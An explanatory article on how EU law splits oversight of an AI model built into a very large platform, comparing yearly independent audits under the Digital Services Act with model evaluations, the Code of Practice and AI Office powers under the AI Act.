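# Who audits an AI model built into a large online platform under EU law

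## What are the two laws, and how can one AI model fall under both?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act are EU regulations that apply directly in every member state. The DSA dates from October 2022 and governs online intermediaries, which are companies such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines that carry, store or help people find material that others have put online. The AI Act dates from June 2024 and governs artificial intelligence as a product. Lawmakers finished the DSA before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, operators of large platforms have added chatbots, AI-written search answers and image generators to their services, so a single AI model can now fall under the DSA as part of a service and under the AI Act as a model.

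Under the DSA, a very large platform or search engine must pay an outside firm to audit it every year. The AI Act has no such requirement for companies that make AI models. Instead, the makers of the most capable models must evaluate them, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), can demand information and run its own tests.

### A model, a chatbot and a social network

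Suppose one company trains a large language model, a second builds a chatbot on it, and a third runs a social network and adds the chatbot to its app.

The first company has made what the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines this as a model that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) report the Commission's rule of thumb that a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video.

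A model has no text box or screen of its own. According to *Recital 97*, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The second company's chatbot is therefore an AI system. The social network is an online service, and the DSA governs it.

Each of the three has a provider, the company legally responsible for it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A company that builds a system around a model, whether its own or someone else's, is a "downstream provider". If the company that runs the social network offered the chatbot under its own brand, it would be the provider of both.

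Companies often hold several of these roles. The social network X has the Grok chatbot in its app, and the same corporate group owns both X and Grok's developer, xAI. Microsoft runs the search engine Bing, but its Copilot assistant uses OpenAI's GPT model, as Meyers and colleagues note. OpenAI provides both GPT and the ChatGPT chatbot, which has counted as a very large search engine under the DSA since August 2026.

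Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties for models continue to apply when a model is built into a system, on top of any duties for the system. The recital also treats a model as placed on the market once the company that made it offers a chatbot that uses it, even if the company never sells the model itself. xAI therefore could not avoid the model rules by keeping Grok inside X.

A platform that buys a model can also become the provider of a new one by retraining it. Meyers and colleagues report that, under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the extra training uses more than a third of the computation spent on the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a small amount of further training, uses far less. So when a platform buys a model, the model's provider and the platform usually remain separate companies.

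### The DSA's rules for very large services

The strictest DSA duties apply to very large online platforms and very large online search engines. Article 33, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, sets the threshold at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission must also designate the service in a formal decision, normally using figures the company reports. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. A designated service that stays under the threshold for a full year loses the status.

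After designation, the provider must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. Under Article 37, it must also undergo an independent audit every year (the platform audit).

These rules apply to the service, so they cover a model as part of it. FRA's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a page by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, quotes Article 34, which requires providers to look for risks that come from the way they have designed or run the service and its "related systems", among them algorithms. A chatbot in a social network's app fits that wording fairly easily.

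A chatbot with its own website was harder to classify under the DSA, which recognises three kinds of intermediary: companies that transmit other people's material, companies that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and companies that host it. In *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024) thought that a stand-alone service that creates new text on request fitted none of these, although they allowed that the line between chatbots and search engines was blurring. A commentary by Verfassungsblog (April 2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, said that the Commission could therefore act against X for having Grok in it, but not necessarily against Grok itself.

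The European Commission's press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" because it can search the web while answering. Agence Europe's earlier article *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source as saying that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok.

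Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. It was based on a count of 159.1 million users in the EU, but *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that this counts users of the search function, while most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat. It compares ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messaging. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) also reads the designation narrowly, as covering search but not chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway. An earlier paper, *Between Search and Platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026), proposed classifying ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform, because it also stores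 users' inputs and the customised chatbots they make. The Commission used the word "hybrid" but designated ChatGPT only as a search engine. On Stan's reading, a platform audit of ChatGPT could miss much of what people do with the model.

### The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has some duties under the AI Act, such as documentation. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have heavier duties on evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security.

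A model belongs to that group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard changes as models improve and is hard to apply in advance, so the Act also sets a numerical threshold. According to *Article 51*, another page of the European Commission's online edition, the law presumes high-impact capabilities when a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion, a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The Commission can also decide to add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can change the threshold.

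A provider whose model is over the threshold can challenge the presumption by arguing that the model's specific characteristics keep it out of the group. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) put the number of models over the threshold at around 25 in 2025 and doubted that computation is the right measure. A smaller model could cause grave harm if built into critical infrastructure, and a larger one might cause none. Meyers and colleagues add that developers keep finding ways to get strong performance from less training. An advantage of the threshold is that companies can work out for themselves whether they have crossed it.

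The DSA threshold is based on a service's number of users and the AI Act threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model, so meeting one does not imply meeting the other. A social network with 100 million European users could run a modest model trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. Its chatbot would belong in the network's DSA risk assessment, but the model's provider would have only the basic AI Act duties unless the Commission designated the model. A developer could also train a model well past the AI Act threshold and sell it only to banks and engineering firms, in which case DSA platform audits would not cover it. Both laws apply, and most of the difficulty arises, when a very capable model is built into a very large service.

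### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Both laws hang their heaviest duties on the phrase "systemic risk", and they mean different things by it.

The DSA has no definition. It has a list, which the CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism at the European University Institute, sorts into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and of the media
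- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, to minors and to people's well-being

These risks all stem from the service and how people use it. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* reports that academic critics object to an open list because it leaves the meaning exposed to political pressure and to bargaining with the platforms. It also raises the question of whether the "system" under assessment is the whole service or one component of it, which matters a good deal for AI.

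The AI Act does define systemic risk, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", through the many products that other companies build on the model. A European Commission question-and-answer page gives the examples of a model that makes weapons easier to develop and people losing control over a model that acts by itself.

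If the social network's chatbot tells millions of users the wrong date for an election, that is a serious DSA risk, but it isn't specific to advanced capabilities, because a simple model could make the same mistake. If the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, that risk fits the AI Act's definition, whether or not the model is built into a social network. Some harms fall under both laws. A model that is unusually good at persuading people, and can talk to a hundred million of them before a vote, is dangerous because of both its capabilities and the service it is built into.

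Calvet-Bademunt and Barata found the two laws' meanings of systemic risk similar in many ways, and both laws' lists of risks include public health, public security and fundamental rights. They worried that both meanings are vague enough for a political body like the Commission to use against lawful speech. The similarity also has a legal consequence. The AI Act presumes, with an exception, that a model embedded in a designated service meets the matching AI Act duties through the DSA's risk rules.

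Carey objects that the AI Act assigns systemic risk to models, while a general-purpose chatbot built on such a model has mostly transparency duties unless it falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. Yet people use the model only through the chatbot. The DSA adds some obligations for chatbots inside designated services, but not for popular chatbots outside them.

### Three jobs called an audit

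In this field, "audit" covers three kinds of work, and people who do one often lack both the skills and the legal powers for the others.

A platform audit is an assurance engagement, similar in form to the audit of a company's accounts. The designated service chooses and pays an outside organisation, the platform auditor, to gather evidence on whether the service has met its DSA duties and to sign a written opinion.

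Model evaluation is technical testing in which evaluators give a model tasks, try to get around its safeguards and record what it does. The model's provider, an outside laboratory or the AI Office can do this. The evaluation produces measurements, such as how often the model helps with a dangerous request, and someone else has to decide whether those results satisfy the law.

A regulator conducts an inspection under its public authority and decides when it happens. The company cannot pick a different inspector, and the findings can lead to a fine. When the Commission designated ChatGPT, it gained such powers over the functions behind the service and any related system.

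In the social network example, a platform auditor could confirm that the network assessed the chatbot's risks before launch without asking the model any questions. An evaluator who shows that the model gives instructions for making explosives may have no opinion on whether the network filed its risk assessment on time. An inspector could ask for both pieces of work and could find that neither was done well.

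### From the first designations to January 2027

- April 2023: the Commission makes its first designations under the DSA, of 19 platforms and search engines.
- February 2024: the DSA begins to apply in full, to smaller services as well.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force, and its duties start to apply in stages.
- Late 2024: nineteen designated services publish their first risk assessments and audit reports, by the count of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research institute at Georgetown University.
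- 2 August 2025: the duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply, according to the European Commission (2025).
- January 2026: the Commission extends its DSA case against X to Grok.
- 27 July 2026: the AI Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act, enters into force.
- August 2026: the AI Office begins to supervise AI systems in designated services, alongside general-purpose models.
- 31 August 2026: the Commission designates ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot in the DSA's top tier.
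- January 2027: the four months' notice ends, and OpenAI must meet the duties of a designated service for ChatGPT.

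## What does a platform's yearly independent audit have to check?

A platform audit covers far more than AI. Article 37 of the final DSA text (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires the auditor to assess whether the designated service complied with all of Chapter III, whose duties range from handling complaints about illegal posts to keeping a public archive of advertisements. The auditor must also check whether the platform has kept any promises it made under EU codes of conduct and crisis protocols. KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that does these audits, reports that new codes on hate speech and disinformation have widened the work. One of the Chapter III duties is to assess systemic risks, and a generative AI feature is one of many things that assessment may cover.

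Article 37 contains little on audit method. The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436*, which the Commission adopted under the DSA.

### The yearly cycle and its deadlines

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Platform | By the day the duties start, four months after the Commission notifies the platform of its designation; then at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact |
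| Mitigation (Article 35) | Platform | No separate date |
| Choice of auditor (Article 37) | Platform | No fixed date, but before any audit work begins |
| Audit and opinion (Article 37) | Platform auditor | At least once a year; the first report within a year of the duties starting |
| Implementation report (Article 37) | Platform | One month after receiving the auditor's recommendations |
| Sending the reports to regulators (Article 42) | Platform | Without undue delay after completing each one |
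| Publication (Article 42) | Platform | Three months after receiving the audit report |

In the risk assessment, the platform must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks the DSA covers and weigh how severe and how probable each one is. It must consider how its algorithms, content moderation, terms of use, advertising and data practices affect those risks. It must also consider whether people could manipulate the service, for instance with fake accounts, and whether the risks differ between regions or languages. The platform must keep the supporting documents for at least three years, and regulators can ask for them.

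Article 35 lists options for the measures that must follow, such as redesigning a feature, adapting an algorithm or verifying users' ages. Another option, prominently marking images, audio and video that could be mistaken for real, is particularly relevant to generative AI.

Next, the platform and its auditor sign an agreement that lists every duty to audit, sets the timetable and provides a way to settle disputes. Before the audit starts, the platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, which are the processes and tests it uses to monitor its own compliance. It must also give the auditor access to the necessary data, staff, premises and test environments. Access to a model bought from another company raises additional problems.

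The European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act* gives the first audit timetable for the 19 services designated in April 2023. Their duties began in August 2023, and their first audit reports were due between 28 August and 4 September 2024. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) is dated 27 August, just before the deadline. The platforms then had three months to publish the reports. They did not have to publish their 2023 risk assessments, because that duty starts with the first audit report.

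A platform publishes its risk assessment, its mitigation measures, the audit report and any implementation report together. It may remove confidential information, or details that could weaken security or harm users, but the European Commission and the national regulator receive the full versions. In its Q&A, the Commission asks platforms to black out these passages visibly and justify each one, and warns that unjustified redactions may breach the DSA. It also asks platforms to publish their latest risk assessment, even if this covers a later period than the audit, so the risk assessment published with an audit report may not have been checked by any auditor.

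### Who may carry out the audit

The auditor must be independent of the platform and of any company connected to it. Article 37 bars a firm that has sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and the firm must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. A firm may not audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten years in a row. Its fee may not depend on the result.

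The European Commission's audit regulation gives examples of work that disqualifies a firm, including software development, advice on internal controls and a one-off test of the platform's content moderation. A laboratory that tested a chatbot's safeguards for the platform before launch would therefore probably have to wait a year before auditing them. An accounting firm that audits the company's financial statements remains eligible.

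The auditor also needs proven expertise in risk management and the technical competence to examine algorithms. Several organisations can share the audit and pool their expertise, provided each is independent. For example, an accounting firm could bring in AI specialists.

The platform itself checks that its auditor meets these conditions. The following year's audit covers whether the platform obeyed Article 37 in the previous audit. If the same firm does both audits, it is judging an arrangement it took part in, and it must explain in the report how it stayed objective.

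### Assurance and the three opinions

An auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the audit regulation defines as high but not absolute. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the first 19 audits, contrasts this with "limited assurance", where an auditor only has to report finding no evidence of a material misstatement. Under the DSA, the auditor must instead state whether the platform complied. Zornetta found few precedents for applying such a high standard to something as hard to quantify as a platform's internal systems.

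The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not affect the conclusion.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

The overall opinion on the DSA duties follows from these conclusions. One negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If there are none, one "positive with comments" conclusion makes the whole opinion "positive with comments". An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance must explain why.

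A platform could therefore receive a negative opinion because of a faulty advertising archive, even if it had handled its AI features well. Anyone interested in those features has to look up the conclusions on Articles 34 and 35.

A positive opinion requires no further steps. If the auditor gives either of the other two opinions, it must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform must then adopt an implementation report within a month, setting out what it will do. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken. A negative opinion does not lead to an automatic fine or force the platform to withdraw a feature. The Commission treats audits as one of several sources of information when it decides whether to act.

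### How an auditor tests whether a platform was diligent

The DSA does not define "diligently", but the European Commission's audit regulation breaks the duty into specific questions. The auditor examines how the platform identified its risks and estimated their probability and severity, what sources it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. On several points the auditor must also judge whether the work was "appropriate", not just whether it was done.

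To answer these questions, the auditor needs audit criteria for judging compliance, which it draws up from benchmarks the platform supplies. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments", according to the regulation's introductory text. This is hard to reconcile with the auditor's duty to judge whether the assessment was appropriate. An auditor who considered a benchmark far too weak would still have grounds for a negative conclusion.

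The auditor also estimates the audit risk, which is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. It depends on three things:

- Inherent risk is the risk of non-compliance that comes from the nature of the service and the duty.
- Control risk is the risk that the platform's internal controls fail to prevent or correct an error in what it reports.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses such an error.

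Accountants often multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to get the overall risk of a wrong conclusion. Suppose an auditor will accept a 5% chance of being wrong about an image generator, and puts the inherent risk at 80% and the control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 12.5%, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.05. The audit regulation does not prescribe this formula, but under it, too, the auditor has to test more when the feature is riskier or the controls are weaker.

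Materiality is how large a failure has to be before it changes the auditor's conclusion. The auditor must state a threshold in words or numbers, but the regulation does not set one. A threshold is hard to choose when failures harm people. If users make a million attempts a month to create sexual images of real people, a filter that stops 99% of them still lets 10,000 succeed.

Auditors rarely check everything, so they take samples. A sample must represent the whole audited period and take account of changes to the service, personalisation and groups such as minors. The auditor must choose it without interference from the platform and justify its size. Even if a filter blocks all 300 randomly chosen attempts to get past it, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), the same rate that let 10,000 images through.

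The regulation distinguishes tests, such as measurements and experiments, from "substantive analytical procedures", in which the auditor analyses information such as logs and technical documents. The auditor must always use both on the platform's internal controls. For mitigation measures, such as an image filter, the auditor must analyse information but has to run tests only if there are reasonable doubts or if tests seem necessary. If the platform checks the filter's error rate every week, that check is an internal control, so the auditor must test it even if they decide not to test the filter.

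The regulation's introductory text, which guides interpretation but creates no duties by itself, is more demanding. It mentions chat functions built on large language models, and says an auditor should first examine the platform's controls and then choose tests according to how robust those controls are. For algorithmic systems in general, including generative models, it recommends tests in simulated environments and adversarial testing, in which the auditor tries to make the system fail.

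### An image editor in a social network

Suppose a social network adds a photo editor built on another company's general-purpose AI model. Users could make a fake nude of a classmate, or a fake photo of a candidate being arrested the week before an election. These uses involve several of the DSA's systemic risks, including illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to minors and elections.

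The platform auditor would probably ask for:

- the risk assessment for the editor, its date, and the date of the launch
- the platform's reasons for treating the editor as a critical feature, or for not doing so
- records of consultations with groups the editor could harm, such as teenagers and female politicians
- the benchmarks for the editor's filters, and every measurement since launch
- logs of blocked and completed edits, with user complaints and the platform's response times
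- a comparison of the risks before and after the platform introduced each safeguard
- a history of changes to the editor, including new versions of the model
- minutes showing how compliance officers and senior management took part in the decisions

Comparing the situation before and after each safeguard matters most for judging results, and the audit regulation specifically requires it. The auditor could also try forbidden edits in a test environment, in several languages and from accounts with different stated ages. The results would go into an annex to the audit report, although the platform could redact parts of the public version.

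Positive audit conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 would mean that the social network had diligently assessed its systemic risks during the audited period and had taken reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Those conclusions would cover the entire service, and the report might not include a separate conclusion on the editor.

The audit's conclusions would reveal little about the underlying model. The editor may be safe only because the social network's filter blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. Another company could use the same model without that filter and get the forbidden images. The auditor would also have no reason to examine abilities the editor does not use, such as writing computer code, or to check whether the model's provider had met its duties under the AI Act. And if the provider replaced the model after the audited period, the conclusions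 would describe an old version.

A negative conclusion would be just as hard to interpret. The social network could receive one for launching the editor before assessing its risks, even if the model had excellent safeguards.

### The assessment before launch and the wait for an audit

A platform must assess a feature before launch only if the feature is "likely to have a critical impact" on the systemic risks covered by the DSA. The European Commission's cases over Grok and TikTok Lite both concern this duty. The DSA does not define "critical", and the platform is the first to judge whether a feature meets that standard. The Commission's Q&A omits the word and refers to features "likely to have an impact", which would cover many more launches, but only the DSA's wording is binding.

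The platform must send the finished assessment to the Commission and the national regulator without undue delay, but it does not need their approval to launch. The public sees the assessment only when the platform publishes its yearly reports. Later, the platform's auditor checks whether the platform identified the right features and assessed them properly.

How long that takes depends on when in the audit year the feature appears. X's second audit covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 (X, 2025). Each audit period must start where the last one ended, so a feature launched on X on 1 July 2025 falls under the third audit. The table assumes that the third audit period also runs to the end of June and that the auditor reports by late August, a year after the previous report. For ChatGPT, the table uses the latest dates the rules allow.

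| Feature | Audited period | Audit report due | Public by | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched on X on 30 June 2025 | August 2024 to June 2025 | Late August 2025 | Late November 2025 | 5 months |
| Launched on X on 1 July 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Late August 2026 | Late November 2026 | 17 months |
| Launched in ChatGPT in early January 2027 | From January 2027 | Early January 2028 | Early April 2028 | 15 months |
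| Already in ChatGPT at its designation on 31 August 2026 | From January 2027 | Early January 2028 | Early April 2028 | 19 months |

A one-day difference in the launch date can thus add a year to the wait. The shorter wait is not much better for the public, because the auditor would have only one day of the feature's operation to examine. Platforms seem to use most of the time they have. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the KPMG journal *Compact*, dates the second audit cycle to late November and early December.

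The Commission should receive the assessment around the time of the launch, and it can demand data from the platform at any point. The audit regulation also allows more frequent audits where necessary. But if the platform decides that a feature is not critical, it may have no separate assessment to send, and the audit may be the first outside check on that decision.

### Criticisms of the audit rules

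The most obvious criticism is that the platform chooses and pays its auditor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) warns of "audit capture", in which an auditor comes to depend on the company it audits and softens its findings. The paper mentions alternatives such as state-funded auditors and compulsory rotation. The DSA does require rotation, but only after ten years, so a firm that began with the first audits could keep the same client until about 2033.

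Large accounting firms did most of the first audits. Zornetta counted nine by EY, four by Deloitte and three by KPMG, and noted that many of these firms already had business relationships with the platforms. Platforms have few alternatives because few organisations have all the expertise the DSA requires, and stricter independence rules would leave even fewer.

Defenders of the system can point out that companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts. The DSA bans fees that depend on the result, and the audit regulation forbids platforms to influence an auditor's methods or findings. Regulators receive the contract between the platform and the auditor with the audit report. These rules make crude pressure risky, but auditors still have an interest in being hired again next year.

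Another complaint is about the benchmarks. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, whom Zornetta quotes, compared the platforms' benchmarks to an "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". Large audit firms also objected during the Commission's consultation, arguing that without common criteria, nobody could compare results across platforms, and that their own independence might suffer.

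The Commission deliberately left the criteria open so that good practice could develop. A marketplace and a video app have different risks, and Solarova and colleagues, though critical of the audits, accept that rigid standards could fail to keep up with changing algorithms. But this flexibility makes trends hard to interpret. KPMG reports that audit outcomes are steadily improving, which may mean that platforms are complying better or that they have learned to write benchmarks they can meet. An auditor's remarks on the benchmarks could help readers tell the difference, but only if the platform leaves those remarks in the public version.

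Critics also argue that auditors check procedures instead of results. Solarova and colleagues compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used an international standard, ISAE 3000, with methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing staff. Those methods suit an accounting control that works the same way every month, but a recommender system keeps changing as it learns from new data.

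One example in the paper is the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which applies when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is under 18. Meta's auditor interpreted "reasonably certain" as referring to the age the user had stated. YouTube's auditor reported checking how the platform separates minors from adults, but published no accuracy figures. TikTok's auditor admitted that it lacked evidence for the whole period on a different duty, which concerns users' control over recommendations. TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor acknowledged such limits, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones on thin published evidence. The paper covers only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may contain more testing.

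Zornetta found that most of the 19 audits relied more on checking samples of decisions and disclosures than on reviewing control systems. But the material came largely from the platforms, and the audits showed little sign of independent testing. This mattered in one case Zornetta cites. FTI Consulting reviewed X's internal processes and found that X was giving researchers the access to public data that the DSA requires, but the Commission preliminarily found that it was not.

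The criticism is only partly fair for Article 34, because a duty to assess risks diligently is largely a duty to follow a good process. But Article 35 requires mitigation measures to be effective, and an auditor cannot establish that from minutes and policies alone.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and record how the algorithms respond. For an image editor, auditors would run accounts that request forbidden edits and count how many requests succeed. The audit regulation already permits such testing. But the researchers note that platforms can change within days or weeks, so auditors would have to repeat the tests throughout the year.

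## Who checks the model itself under the AI Act?

The company that made the model does most of the checking, since the AI Act requires no yearly independent audit. Outside evaluators are involved mainly through the voluntary Code of Practice, and the AI Office can itself examine a model when it has grounds to do so.

As Carey notes, the Act requires some high-risk AI systems to go through a third-party conformity assessment. Lawmakers added general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared, and did not require an equivalent assessment for them.

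### What the Act itself requires

Article 53 places four main duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53*, a law firm's online copy of the provision, sets out the first two. A provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also prepare information for companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. The other two duties are to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to summarise the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office.

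Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that free open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties. A social network that buys a model would receive the information meant for downstream companies. But Article 53 gives it no right to the fuller documentation kept for the authorities, and no outsider has to review either set of documents.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it. According to SpringLex's *Article 55* (2024), the provider must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

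Article 55 does not specify who should do the testing, so a provider can use its own staff for all of it. It also does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Carey objects that this leaves key decisions about systemic risk to private companies. The DSA also leaves the first assessment to the company, but an auditor then reviews it.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns these short provisions into detailed commitments. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright cover Article 53, and its third chapter, on safety and security, covers Article 55. CSET, a research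 centre at Georgetown University, called the third chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

Few companies need the third chapter. The experts who led the drafting had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

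The chapter itself, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lists four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance because a model makes weapons much easier to develop
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
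- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples they have to consider include child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and threats to democratic processes. These also concern platforms under the DSA. But the AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly, so a provider could argue that fake nudes fall outside its assessment because much weaker models can make them.

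#### The safety framework

Each signatory writes a safety framework, its standing policy for managing systemic risk. The framework divides each of the four listed risks into tiers based on measurable capabilities. A tier for biological risk might begin where a model helps untrained people complete most steps of growing a pathogen. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do now. The signatory describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its future models will reach the next tier. It chooses the tiers itself but has to justify them, and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework.

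At least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, the provider must review whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. This review is the closest thing to a platform audit in the EU's rules for models and covers similar questions, but the provider carries it out itself. One way to meet the Code's governance rules is to have an internal audit function report to the board, with outside assurance only "as appropriate".

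#### The model report

Before releasing a model, the provider identifies and analyses its systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risks are not acceptable, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the process.

The provider sends the results to the AI Office in a model report, which includes:

- the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
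- all relevant evaluation results, with a description of how the testers obtained them
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any

The random samples let the AI Office see how the model responded as well as how it scored. If the AI Office later asks for more samples, the provider must supply them.

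The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The Code does not require the provider to wait for the AI Office's approval before launching.

A provider must update the report when it has reason to think its case for release no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a material change in how AI systems use the model. Adding an existing model to a social network with 100 million users could be such a change. For its most capable models, the provider must send an update at least every six months. This does not apply if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

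Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines, which run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

### When outsiders must test a model

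The first draft of the Code, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, would have required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and outside evaluators. The final version still requires outside testing, with two exceptions, but no longer lists the AI Office as an example of a tester.

Under the rule, qualified outside evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests. They need expertise in that risk, experience evaluating models and adequate information security. They may not depend on the provider financially or operationally, and the provider may not control their conclusions. They must get enough access, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

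The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, a provider that has put its flagship model through the full process can release a smaller, cheaper version without outside tests if the smaller model scores no higher on up-to-date benchmarks, creates no materially different ways for harm to happen, and has no other difference the provider knows of that would materially increase the risk. For such a model, the provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of the model report or give outside researchers access after release.

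However, a reference model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the process if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A company can therefore use an older model that no outsider ever tested to exempt a newer one from outside testing. The benchmark condition limits this exemption, because a new model at the frontier of capabilities will score well above anything from before July 2025.

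The second exception applies when a provider searches for qualified evaluators but cannot appoint any. The search must start early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and the provider must promptly contact any evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the provider can release the model without outside tests, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable and justify the omission in the model report. A company in a hurry has little reason to search hard, so much depends on how closely the AI Office reviews those justifications.

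After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exception applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

### Who has signed, and what happens to those who have not

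By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories when the first list came out in August 2025.

xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. TechInformed reported that it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". It must therefore show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it, on the grounds that the Code restricts innovation. No Chinese developer appeared on the first list, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list in September 2026.

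Meta's refusal to sign the Code matters especially for platforms, because it both develops AI models and runs Facebook and Instagram, which are designated services. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but the commitments to bring in outside evaluators and update a model report every six months exist only in the Code, so they do not bind Meta.

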